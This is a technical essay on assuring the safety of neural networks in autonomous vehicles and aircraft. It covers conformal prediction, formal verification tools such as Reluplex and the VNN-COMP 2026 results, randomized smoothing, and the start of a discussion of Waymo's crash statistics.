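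Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced the idea in their 1998 paper *Learning by Transduction*. Their method uses support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on only a few training examples, called support vectors. It fits the classifier to the training data plus the new example, once with each possible label, then chooses one label and rejects the other. Suppose there are 800 training examples, and the fit with the rejected label has 40 support vectors, including the new example. If that label were correct, the new example would be no more likely than any other to be a support vector, so its chance of being one would be 40 in 801, or about 5%. That figure measures the doubt about the chosen label.

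In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s, choosing the label with the least doubt produced five errors in 100, compared with one for the standard machine. Gammerman and colleagues therefore kept the standard machine's predictions and attached their measure of doubt to them. The guarantee limits the chance that a prediction is both confident and wrong. If that chance is at most 5% and only a tenth of predictions are confident, half of the confident ones could still be wrong.

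Refitting a large neural network for every candidate answer takes too much computation. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which trains the network only once and is now the most common version of conformal prediction.

### From a score to a set of answers

Split conformal prediction has five steps:

1. Train the network and leave it unchanged from then on.
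2. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly. For a classifier, one minus the softmax score of the answer will do.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
4. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new input, put every answer whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

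Suppose engineers calibrate the pedestrian detector on 99 dusk images and accept a 10% error rate. Then k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every answer with a softmax score of at least 0.04. For the dusk scene, the set is "empty road or pedestrian", because "pedestrian" has a softmax score of 0.046 and "cyclist" only 0.028. A car that brakes whenever the set includes "pedestrian" would brake.

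The threshold is so high because this detector does badly at dusk. On 99 daytime images, the 90th smallest score might be 0.30, so the set would include only answers with a softmax score of at least 0.70. For the dusk scene, that would leave only "empty road".

An unclear daytime image with softmax scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would get an empty set, which cannot contain the true answer. The 90% is therefore a success rate over many cases, not the probability that a particular set is right.

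For a numerical output, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the simplest score is the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error is 4 metres, every interval is the network's estimate plus or minus 4 metres, whether the pedestrian is near and well lit or far away in the dark. Dividing each error by an estimate of its typical size, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions, makes the interval width vary with the input. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 metre for a near pedestrian and 3 metres for a distant one, and the 90th smallest ratio of error to standard deviation is 2. The intervals are then plus or minus 2 metres and 6 metres. If the errors followed a bell curve with the ensemble's standard deviations, the ratio would be about 1.64, so calibration has also corrected the ensemble's overconfidence.

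Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score the most important choice in applying the method. The coverage guarantee holds even with a bad score, but the sets can be too large to be useful. If most sets contain all three answers, the car will brake for nearly everything.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed collection.

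Adding the unknown score of the new image's true answer to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores, which are exchangeable too because the network is fixed. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If it ranks 90th or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them, and the set contains the true answer. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, and the set misses the true answer. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%, the chance that the new score ranks 90th or lower.

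For other numbers, coverage without ties is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage. These results do not depend on the network's accuracy, but a poor network produces larger prediction sets.

The exchangeability assumption is easy to break by accident. If the calibration images were also training images, the network would fit them unusually well and the threshold would be too low. Choosing between two detectors by their errors on the calibration images also voids the guarantee, because the choice favours the detector that happens to do better on those images. Successive video frames of one pedestrian resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from tomorrow's drive, so 99 frames from one clip are not exchangeable with it. Distribution shift also breaks the assumption. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method relax exchangeability,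 but they need further assumptions or give weaker guarantees.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. An engineering team usually has one calibration set and may use its threshold for years, so the coverage of that particular threshold matters more. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a known distribution, the beta distribution, with mean 1 − α and variance

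$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target error rate, coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. This falls to about 1 point with 999 cases and 0.3 points with 9,999. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) warns that users who ask for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% when the calibration set is small. With 99 cases, about 6% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85%.

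Engineers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold. To be 95% confident that their particular threshold covers at least 90% of cases, they can use the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th. Coverage would then fall short only if four or fewer of the 99 scores lay in the top tenth of the true distribution, which has a probability of 2.5%. With the 94th smallest score, the probability of falling short would be 6.1%, above the 5% allowed. The higher threshold makes the prediction sets larger, so they cover 95% of cases on average. This guarantee requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

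Another remedy is to use the labelled data more efficiently. Full conformal prediction, which descends from the 1998 method, uses every labelled case for both training and calibration but has to refit the model for each candidate answer. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu made this practical for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, by keeping a large network fixed and refitting only a simple classifier on top of it. A quick conformal step with an error rate of 0.5% first discarded unlikely classes, and the full method chose among the rest. For a total error rate of 10%, the full method can have an error rate of 9.5%, because the chance that either step loses the true answer is at most the sum of their error rates.

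The procedure took about 30 milliseconds per image, and its coverage was more stable than that of split methods in experiments, though there is no general proof of this stability. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a score for which full conformal prediction with a 10% error rate has zero coverage on nearly 10% of large training sets. The score is contrived, but it shows that the average guarantee alone does not ensure coverage for a team with one dataset.

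### How an average can hide a group that is always missed

The basic guarantee is for marginal coverage, which, like calibration, is an average over all cases. Suppose a detector processes 950 daytime images and 50 dusk images, and its prediction sets contain the true answer for 900 of the daytime images and none of the dusk images. Coverage is 900 out of 1,000, the guaranteed 90%, even though the sets fail on every dusk image. Something close to this can easily happen, because most of the calibration images are daytime images, so they largely determine the threshold.

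Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. A model has memorised the 90% of cases it saw in training and learned nothing about the rest. Prediction sets that contain the correct label for every familiar case and for none of the unfamiliar ones still reach 90% coverage, although a user most needs a warning about the unfamiliar cases.

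Rare answers cause the same problem. If 1% of images show a pedestrian and the rest show an empty road, a program that always outputs "empty road" has 99% coverage and misses every pedestrian.

What a safety engineer would like is conditional coverage, which means 90% coverage for each individual input:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible data distribution when inputs vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by comparing the real world with a second world that is the same except that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces exactly image x with answer y. Here x can be any image and y any answer, however absurd, such as a distance of 900 metres. The real world has no chance of producing exactly x, so in the second world the answer for x is always y. A method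 with conditional coverage must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time in the second world.

With n cases of data, however, the chance that the special case appears at all is at most nε. The data would therefore usually look the same in both worlds, so in the real world the method must include y for x with a probability of at least 0.9 − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability must be at least 0.9 for every answer, even absurd ones. Intervals for distance would have infinite average length. A program that ignored the image and output the full set of possible answers 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would be just as informative.

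The result applies even when the real distribution is smooth and simple, because the method must also allow for distributions that are not. Pixel values are not strictly continuous, but the argument still holds approximately because a camera practically never records exactly the same image twice. Methods can avoid the result by assuming that similar images have similar answers, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

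### Partial remedies

Engineers can guarantee coverage for groups they define in advance, such as day and dusk, by calibrating a separate threshold for each one. The proof above then applies within each group. Each group needs enough calibration cases. At a 10% error rate, the prediction sets for a group with fewer than nine cases contain every possible answer.

The groups can also be the true labels, which solves the problem of the rare pedestrian. The true label of a new image is unknown, so the method compares each candidate label's score with a threshold computed from calibration images that have that label. "Pedestrian" stays in the set unless its score is above the threshold from images that show pedestrians. At least 90% of images with a pedestrian will then have "pedestrian" in the set, however rare pedestrians are. This guarantee is much more relevant than marginal coverage for a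 detector that triggers braking.

Separate thresholds become impractical when groups overlap, as dusk, rain and children do. Zhou and colleagues use a method that Gibbs and colleagues developed for this case. The threshold for an image is a base value plus an adjustment for each group the image belongs to. If the base is 0.40 and the adjustments are 0.35 for dusk and 0.15 for rain, the threshold for a rainy image at dusk is 0.90. The method chooses these numbers to minimise a penalty. At a 10% error rate, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. To preserve exchangeability, the method includes the new image in the fit and repeats the fit for each candidate answer.

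All this assumes someone has thought of the right groups. Zhou and colleagues instead train a second model to predict when the main network will be wrong, and group cases by predicted reliability. This could single out dusk scenes even if nobody had specified dusk as a group. The coverage guarantee holds for the groups the second model defines, but it weakens for groups defined by the network's true reliability as the second model misassigns more cases.

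A blunter approach protects every group above a certain size, whether or not anyone has identified it. To get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, engineers can run ordinary conformal prediction with an error rate of 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its cases. The prediction sets become much larger, however, and a theorem in the book by Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that little of this increase is avoidable. For continuous inputs and numerical answers, any method with this protection must produce intervals whose average length is at least 90% of that of the shortest possible intervals with 99.5% coverage.

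Conformalized quantile regression, which the book credits to Romano and colleagues, is meant to improve conditional coverage. Engineers train a network to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answer, so that its intervals can be narrow by day and wide at dusk. The score is the distance from the true answer to the nearest end of the interval, counted as negative if the answer lies inside. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 1 metre, the method moves both ends of every interval outwards by 1 metre. An interval of 18 to 22 metres becomes 17 to 23, and one of 15 to 30 becomes 14 to 31. If that score were negative, the intervals would shrink instead. The method guarantees only marginal coverage, so if the network underestimates the spread at dusk, coverage there can remain too low.

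Distribution shift makes conditional coverage even harder to achieve. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing corrections for shift can preserve average coverage without controlling errors at individual inputs.

### Limiting errors other than a missed answer

Many outputs should not be judged by whether they contain the exact answer. For example, a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to a pedestrian will almost never get every pixel right, and a car does not need it to. Instead of measuring whether the set misses the answer, conformal risk control can use any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the output becomes more cautious, such as the share of the pedestrian's pixels that the network fails to mark.

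A single setting λ controls the caution. Raising it lowers the probability at which the network marks a pixel, so the network marks more pixels and misses fewer. Engineers choose the smallest λ for which the average loss on n calibration images satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

With 99 images of pedestrians and a target of 10%, the limit is about 9.09%, so the calibration losses add up to at most 9. Even if the new image had the worst possible loss of 1, the average over all 100 images would be at most 10%. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as the one engineers would pick if they could see all 100 labels and aimed for 10%. With the setting based on all 100 labels, the new image's expected loss is at most 10%, because it is equally likely to be any of the 100, and choosing a more cautious setting cannot raise that expected loss.

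This bound also applies to an average loss, so the choice of loss matters. An average of 10% missed pixels could mean a thin missing edge around every pedestrian, or one pedestrian in ten missed completely. An engineer who cares about the second case should use a loss of 1 whenever the network misses most of a person and 0 otherwise. The bound also does not limit false alarms, which increase as the network marks more pixels.

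A stricter version holds with high probability for the calibration set that engineers actually have. They add a safety margin to the average calibration loss before comparing it with the target. For independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that works for any loss between 0 and 1:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the average calibration loss must be at most 6.1% to support a 10% bound.

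### When the bound changes the robot's behaviour

A robot's response to an error bound can change the data it encounters next, which does not happen with a fixed collection of images. If the bound shows that its position estimate may be wrong by 2 metres, the robot will keep further from obstacles and so follow a different path. Its errors on that path may be larger or smaller than those in the calibration data.

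*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of robots. In one application, robots share measurements to track a moving target, and each robot's score is its worst error during a mission. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so their errors are not independent. The paper therefore uses whole missions as calibration cases and combines the robots' scores into one score per mission for each type of robot. If at least four of five robots must stay within the bound, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of their five scores.

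After each batch of missions, the method updates the robots' safety margins. It also calculates a limit on how much the new margins could increase the scores, and adds this limit to the threshold. If the threshold is 2 metres and the change in behaviour can add at most 0.5 metres, the bound becomes 2.5 metres. The original coverage guarantee then still holds for the changed behaviour. Cherenson and Panagou also applied the method to robots that carry a load together and to robots that move in formation around obstacles.

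The limit on the increase comes from equations for how the robots move and communicate, so the bound now depends on trusting a model, and the guarantee can fail if those equations are wrong. A car that slows down when its prediction set includes a pedestrian would have the same problem, because slowing down changes the images its camera records next.

### How small an error rate the data can support

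Conformal prediction works with very little data when the tolerable error rate is around 10%, but safety-critical systems often need rates thousands of times lower. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so k cannot be larger than n. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

With fewer cases, no finite threshold can guarantee the coverage, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer. The table shows the smallest number of calibration cases at which the prediction set can exclude an answer, first for the average guarantee and then for 95% confidence in the coverage of one threshold. The second figure is the smallest n for which (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 5%.

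| Tolerable error rate | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | About 3 million |

These minimum sizes may still give useless prediction sets, because the threshold is then the highest score in the calibration set, and one mislabeled image could determine it. If people mislabel one image in 1,000, a million images will include about 1,000 wrong labels. An accurate network will give many of those labels a softmax score near zero, which pushes the threshold so high that most prediction sets contain every possible answer.

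Guaranteeing an error rate for each group separately multiplies the amount of data required. A guarantee of at most one error in a million for pedestrians at dusk requires about a million of them in the calibration set. If only 2% of the pedestrians a fleet encounters are at dusk, it would have to record and label about 50 million encounters to collect that many.

Repeated use also increases the amount of calibration data needed. Suppose there must be a 99% chance that a car's next 100 prediction sets are all right. The simplest way to guarantee this is to limit each set's error rate to 1 in 10,000, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. This raises the minimum calibration set from 99 cases for one prediction set to 9,999.

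Error rates of about 1% are far more practical. A detector calibrated on 9,999 independent images of pedestrians could produce prediction sets that include "pedestrian" for 99% of such images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the whole system may miss only one pedestrian in a million, its other safeguards must catch all but one in 10,000 of the pedestrians that the sets miss.

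## Mathematical proof about what a network can output

Some researchers argue that no test sample is large enough for the gravest hazards, and that engineers should prove a safety property for every input in a region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this argument about ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a neural network accepts any distance, angle and speed in a continuous range, so a dangerous input can lie between two tested ones. A proof covers every input in the region, regardless of how often each occurs, so a distribution shift within the region cannot weaken it.

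A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of forbidden outputs. The question is whether any input in X produces an output in U:

$$\text{Is there an } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) \in U\,?$$

For ACAS Xu, the input set X could be every encounter with another aircraft straight ahead, and the forbidden set U could be every output that advises no turn. The task is to find a counterexample, which is an input in X that produces an output in U, or to prove that none exists. A method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete method may fail to prove a true property.

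Proving what a ReLU network can output can take a very long time. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by building networks that encode logic puzzles, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical methods try to rule out most combinations without examining them one by one.

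### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

Up to x = 0.5, the second term is zero and y equals x. Beyond that, y is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. The true range of the output is therefore 0 to 0.5. Suppose a safety requirement limits y to 0.8. The network meets this requirement, but an automatic method still has to prove that it does.

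Nobody can find a large network's output range this way. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) define the exact bounds as the minimum and maximum output over all permitted inputs, and note that finding them takes a lot of computation when many inputs vary. Verifiers therefore start with bounds that are easier to compute, which may be too wide but are never too narrow.

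Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to get such bounds, passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The value x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The first term minus the second therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.8.

The range is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. An output of −0.5 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. In a deep network, each layer starts from the previous layer's loose ranges, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

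Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any slope a from 0 to 1,

$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For the term ReLU(x − 0.5), l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5x. The output y is then at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. With a = 0 in the lower line, y is at most x, so the upper bound is still 1, which is too loose to prove the limit. With a = 1, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so the bounds give the exact range, 0 to 0.5.

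The other remedy is splitting. A verifier can divide the inputs into smaller ranges and bound the output on each one, or it can split on the state of a ReLU. If x − 0.5 is negative, y equals x, which is below 0.5. Otherwise, y equals 0.5. Both cases are linear, so the bounds are exact.

| Method | Bounds on y | Proves that y is at most 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| Interval arithmetic on two halves of the input range | 0 to 1 | No |
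| Interval arithmetic on four quarters | 0 to 0.75 | Yes |
| Linear relaxation, a = 0 | 0 to 1 | No |
| Linear relaxation, a = 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Splitting on the state of the ReLU | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |

Splitting input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 pieces, but doing the same for 3,000 pixel values produces more than 10⁹⁰⁰. For images, verifiers therefore mostly split on ReLUs, and only where the linear bounds are too loose.

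### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex was the first method to prove useful properties of networks with hundreds of ReLUs. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects these violations one at a time.

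Suppose an engineer asks whether the small network can output 0.4. Starting with x = 0, the algorithm sets y to 0.4, which requires the first ReLU to output 0.4. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the algorithm raises x to 0.4. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.1 and an output of 0, which is correct for a ReLU, so the algorithm has found a solution, x = 0.4, without splitting. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only if its input and output still disagreed after five repairs.

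The original ACAS Xu design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table using less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

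Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them state that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. They proved both for all 42 networks to which the properties applied, taking about eight hours for one and three and a half for the other. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more.

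When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network did neither and contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property turned out to be a bad requirement. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. The behaviour proved acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant.

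### What verifiers could do in 2026

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a common design for images, but most leading tools now rely on linear bounds and splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on networks with from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. Three solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within 116 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them.

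In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It automatically tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, then splits the problem into cases where necessary and handles many of them at once on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second in the main track, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

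The 94% depends heavily on which problems the participants proposed. Nearly a third involve small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Its results on other sets varied widely:

| Problem set | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
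| Simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable, deliberately hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has far more parameters than the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000, but in some of its verification problems only one pixel can change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to +1 or −1.

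Training a network to make proofs easier can reduce its accuracy. One classifier in the competition classified 57% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 8 levels out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 2 levels, classified 84% correctly, and the proofs for that smaller limit covered 66%. A safety engineer would have to weigh the proofs against mistakes that a more accurate network might avoid.

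The verifiers also produce errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. False proofs are more serious than false counterexamples because they could lead engineers to put a dangerous network into service, whereas false counterexamples waste engineers' time.

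False proofs are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That problem set excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared every network safe would seldom be contradicted. ACT may have found better proofs, but its score alone is weak evidence of that. SobolBox sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling and searching for violations, and its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound.

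One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with hidden counterexamples. On one such set, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. A stronger remedy is to make each tool output a proof that a simpler, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### The network in the proof and the network in the car

A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A graphics processor may add thousands of terms in a different order from the computer that ran the verifier, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs.

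The verifier's own arithmetic can also cause errors. Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks and corrections increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

Rounding also complicated the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules required the input to obey its limits exactly and used one fixed program to compute the output. If the output met the counterexample condition only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Results very close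 to the limit can still change with the software or processor.

Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter limit than they need. If the network's output y must stay below 0.8 and they can show that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that y stays below 0.799 in exact arithmetic. They also have to verify the final version of the network, because a proof about the original weights does not automatically apply after someone compresses them to fit a car's processor. A proof about the network also does not cover errors in the code that prepares the camera image.

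### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for other verifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it works on any classifier without modification, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the original network.

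Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change if the image moves by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

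Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the pixel values. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, this allows a change of almost 0.64 in one pixel value, or almost 0.064 in each of 100 pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst-case classifier. Moving the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. When there are two possible answers, this shift takes the most votes from the leading answer if the boundary between them is flat and perpendicular to the movement. With p_A = 0.9, 90% of the cloud lies on one side of that boundary, so the boundary is 1.28σ from the cloud's centre. The vote can change only when the centre reaches the boundary, which for σ = 0.5 requires a movement of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Any other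 classifier with the same p_A tolerates at least as large a movement in that direction.

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely answer and 100,000 more to put a lower limit on its probability. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whereas a sound deterministic verifier has no such chance of error. Unlike the guarantee from conformal prediction, this one does not assume that future images resemble past ones, because the randomness comes from computer-generated noise. Engineers can also create more samples whenever they have the computing time.

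*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more noisy copies of the input. But when all the copies receive the same answer, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies for the same radius. Computation time is a bigger obstacle than the error rate. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, which is acceptable for recorded test images but too slow for a moving car.

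Taking the vote without computing a certificate is faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' method took 0.15 seconds per image but gave no answer for 12% of images. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Their ImageNet classifiers gave correct answers with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and with a radius of 3 for 12%.

### The specification problem for perception

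The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover only small changes to particular images or networks with a few meaningful inputs. None of them supplies the missing definition of an image that shows a pedestrian. Rueß and Burton call such a difference between the intended and specified functions a semantic gap.

Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. A robust answer can still be wrong. In the dusk scene, the detector answered "empty road" although a person was there. If 90% of noisy copies gave the same answer, smoothing would certify that wrong answer for every image within a distance of 0.64.

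The changes can also be extremely small. One set of competition problems involves a moving camera, with example limits of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car's camera shakes far more than that. Even proofs around 10,000 test images would leave out nearly every image the car will encounter, such as one of a new pedestrian in a different coat.

Advocates of proof reply that many safety-critical networks do not process images. A controller with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, can have a complete specification. Another set of 80 problems required proof that a controller keeps a small drone stable, and two tools solved them all. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall as the drone moves towards its resting state. If it falls from every state in a region, the drone cannot drift away. The problems modelled the drone's physics with a small neural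 network, so the result applies to a real drone only as far as that model is accurate.

Closed-loop proofs cover the controller and the vehicle together. For emergency braking, Rueß and Burton set the goal of identifying a set of safe states and showing that braking from any of them keeps the car within the set. A verifier can do this in time steps. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 20 to 21 metres away, and the controller brakes at between 4 and 5 metres per second squared. After one second, the car is 12 to 13.5 metres away and travelling at 5 to 6 metres per second. The verifier uses these ranges as inputs for the next step and continues until the car stops.

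The ranges again include impossible combinations of distance and speed. A car that is 12 metres away must have braked at the weaker rate, so its speed is 6 metres per second, but the ranges also allow 5. Such errors can build up over many steps until the verifier cannot rule out a collision that would never happen. Tighter bounds help, but proofs over long periods remain harder than proofs about one output.

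For camera inputs, one approach replaces the undefined set of real images with images from a generative network. In a competition problem about an aircraft on a taxiway, this network generates a camera view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Joining it to the controller gives a single network with those four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 problems of this kind. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they exclude glare on wet tarmac if the generator never produces it.

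Another approach is to assume a limit on the perception system's error. For example, engineers could assume that the measured distance to an obstacle is within 2 metres of the truth, then prove that the controller stops the car in time for every error up to that size. The proof does not cover larger errors, or cases where the detector misses a pedestrian altogether and there is no measured distance. Engineers therefore still need evidence of how often these failures occur.

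## Testing and service records, and how low a failure rate they can show

Engineers can run the whole system in use and record how often harm results, without having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The count includes harm from failures of the network, the sensors and the brakes, and from hazards that nobody thought to specify. Supporters of this approach argue that the complete system's failure rate in use is what matters, and that engineers can measure it. However, the worst failures are rare, so measuring their rate may take more driving than any fleet has done.

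### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage without a human driver, unlike most of its competitors. By the end of June 2026 this had reached 271.3 million miles across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, when about 58 would be expected at the human rate.

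Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. It also weights each district's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If 70% of those miles were in a district with five human crashes per million miles and 30% in a district with one, the benchmark would be 3.8, even if human drivers split their miles equally between the two and averaged three.

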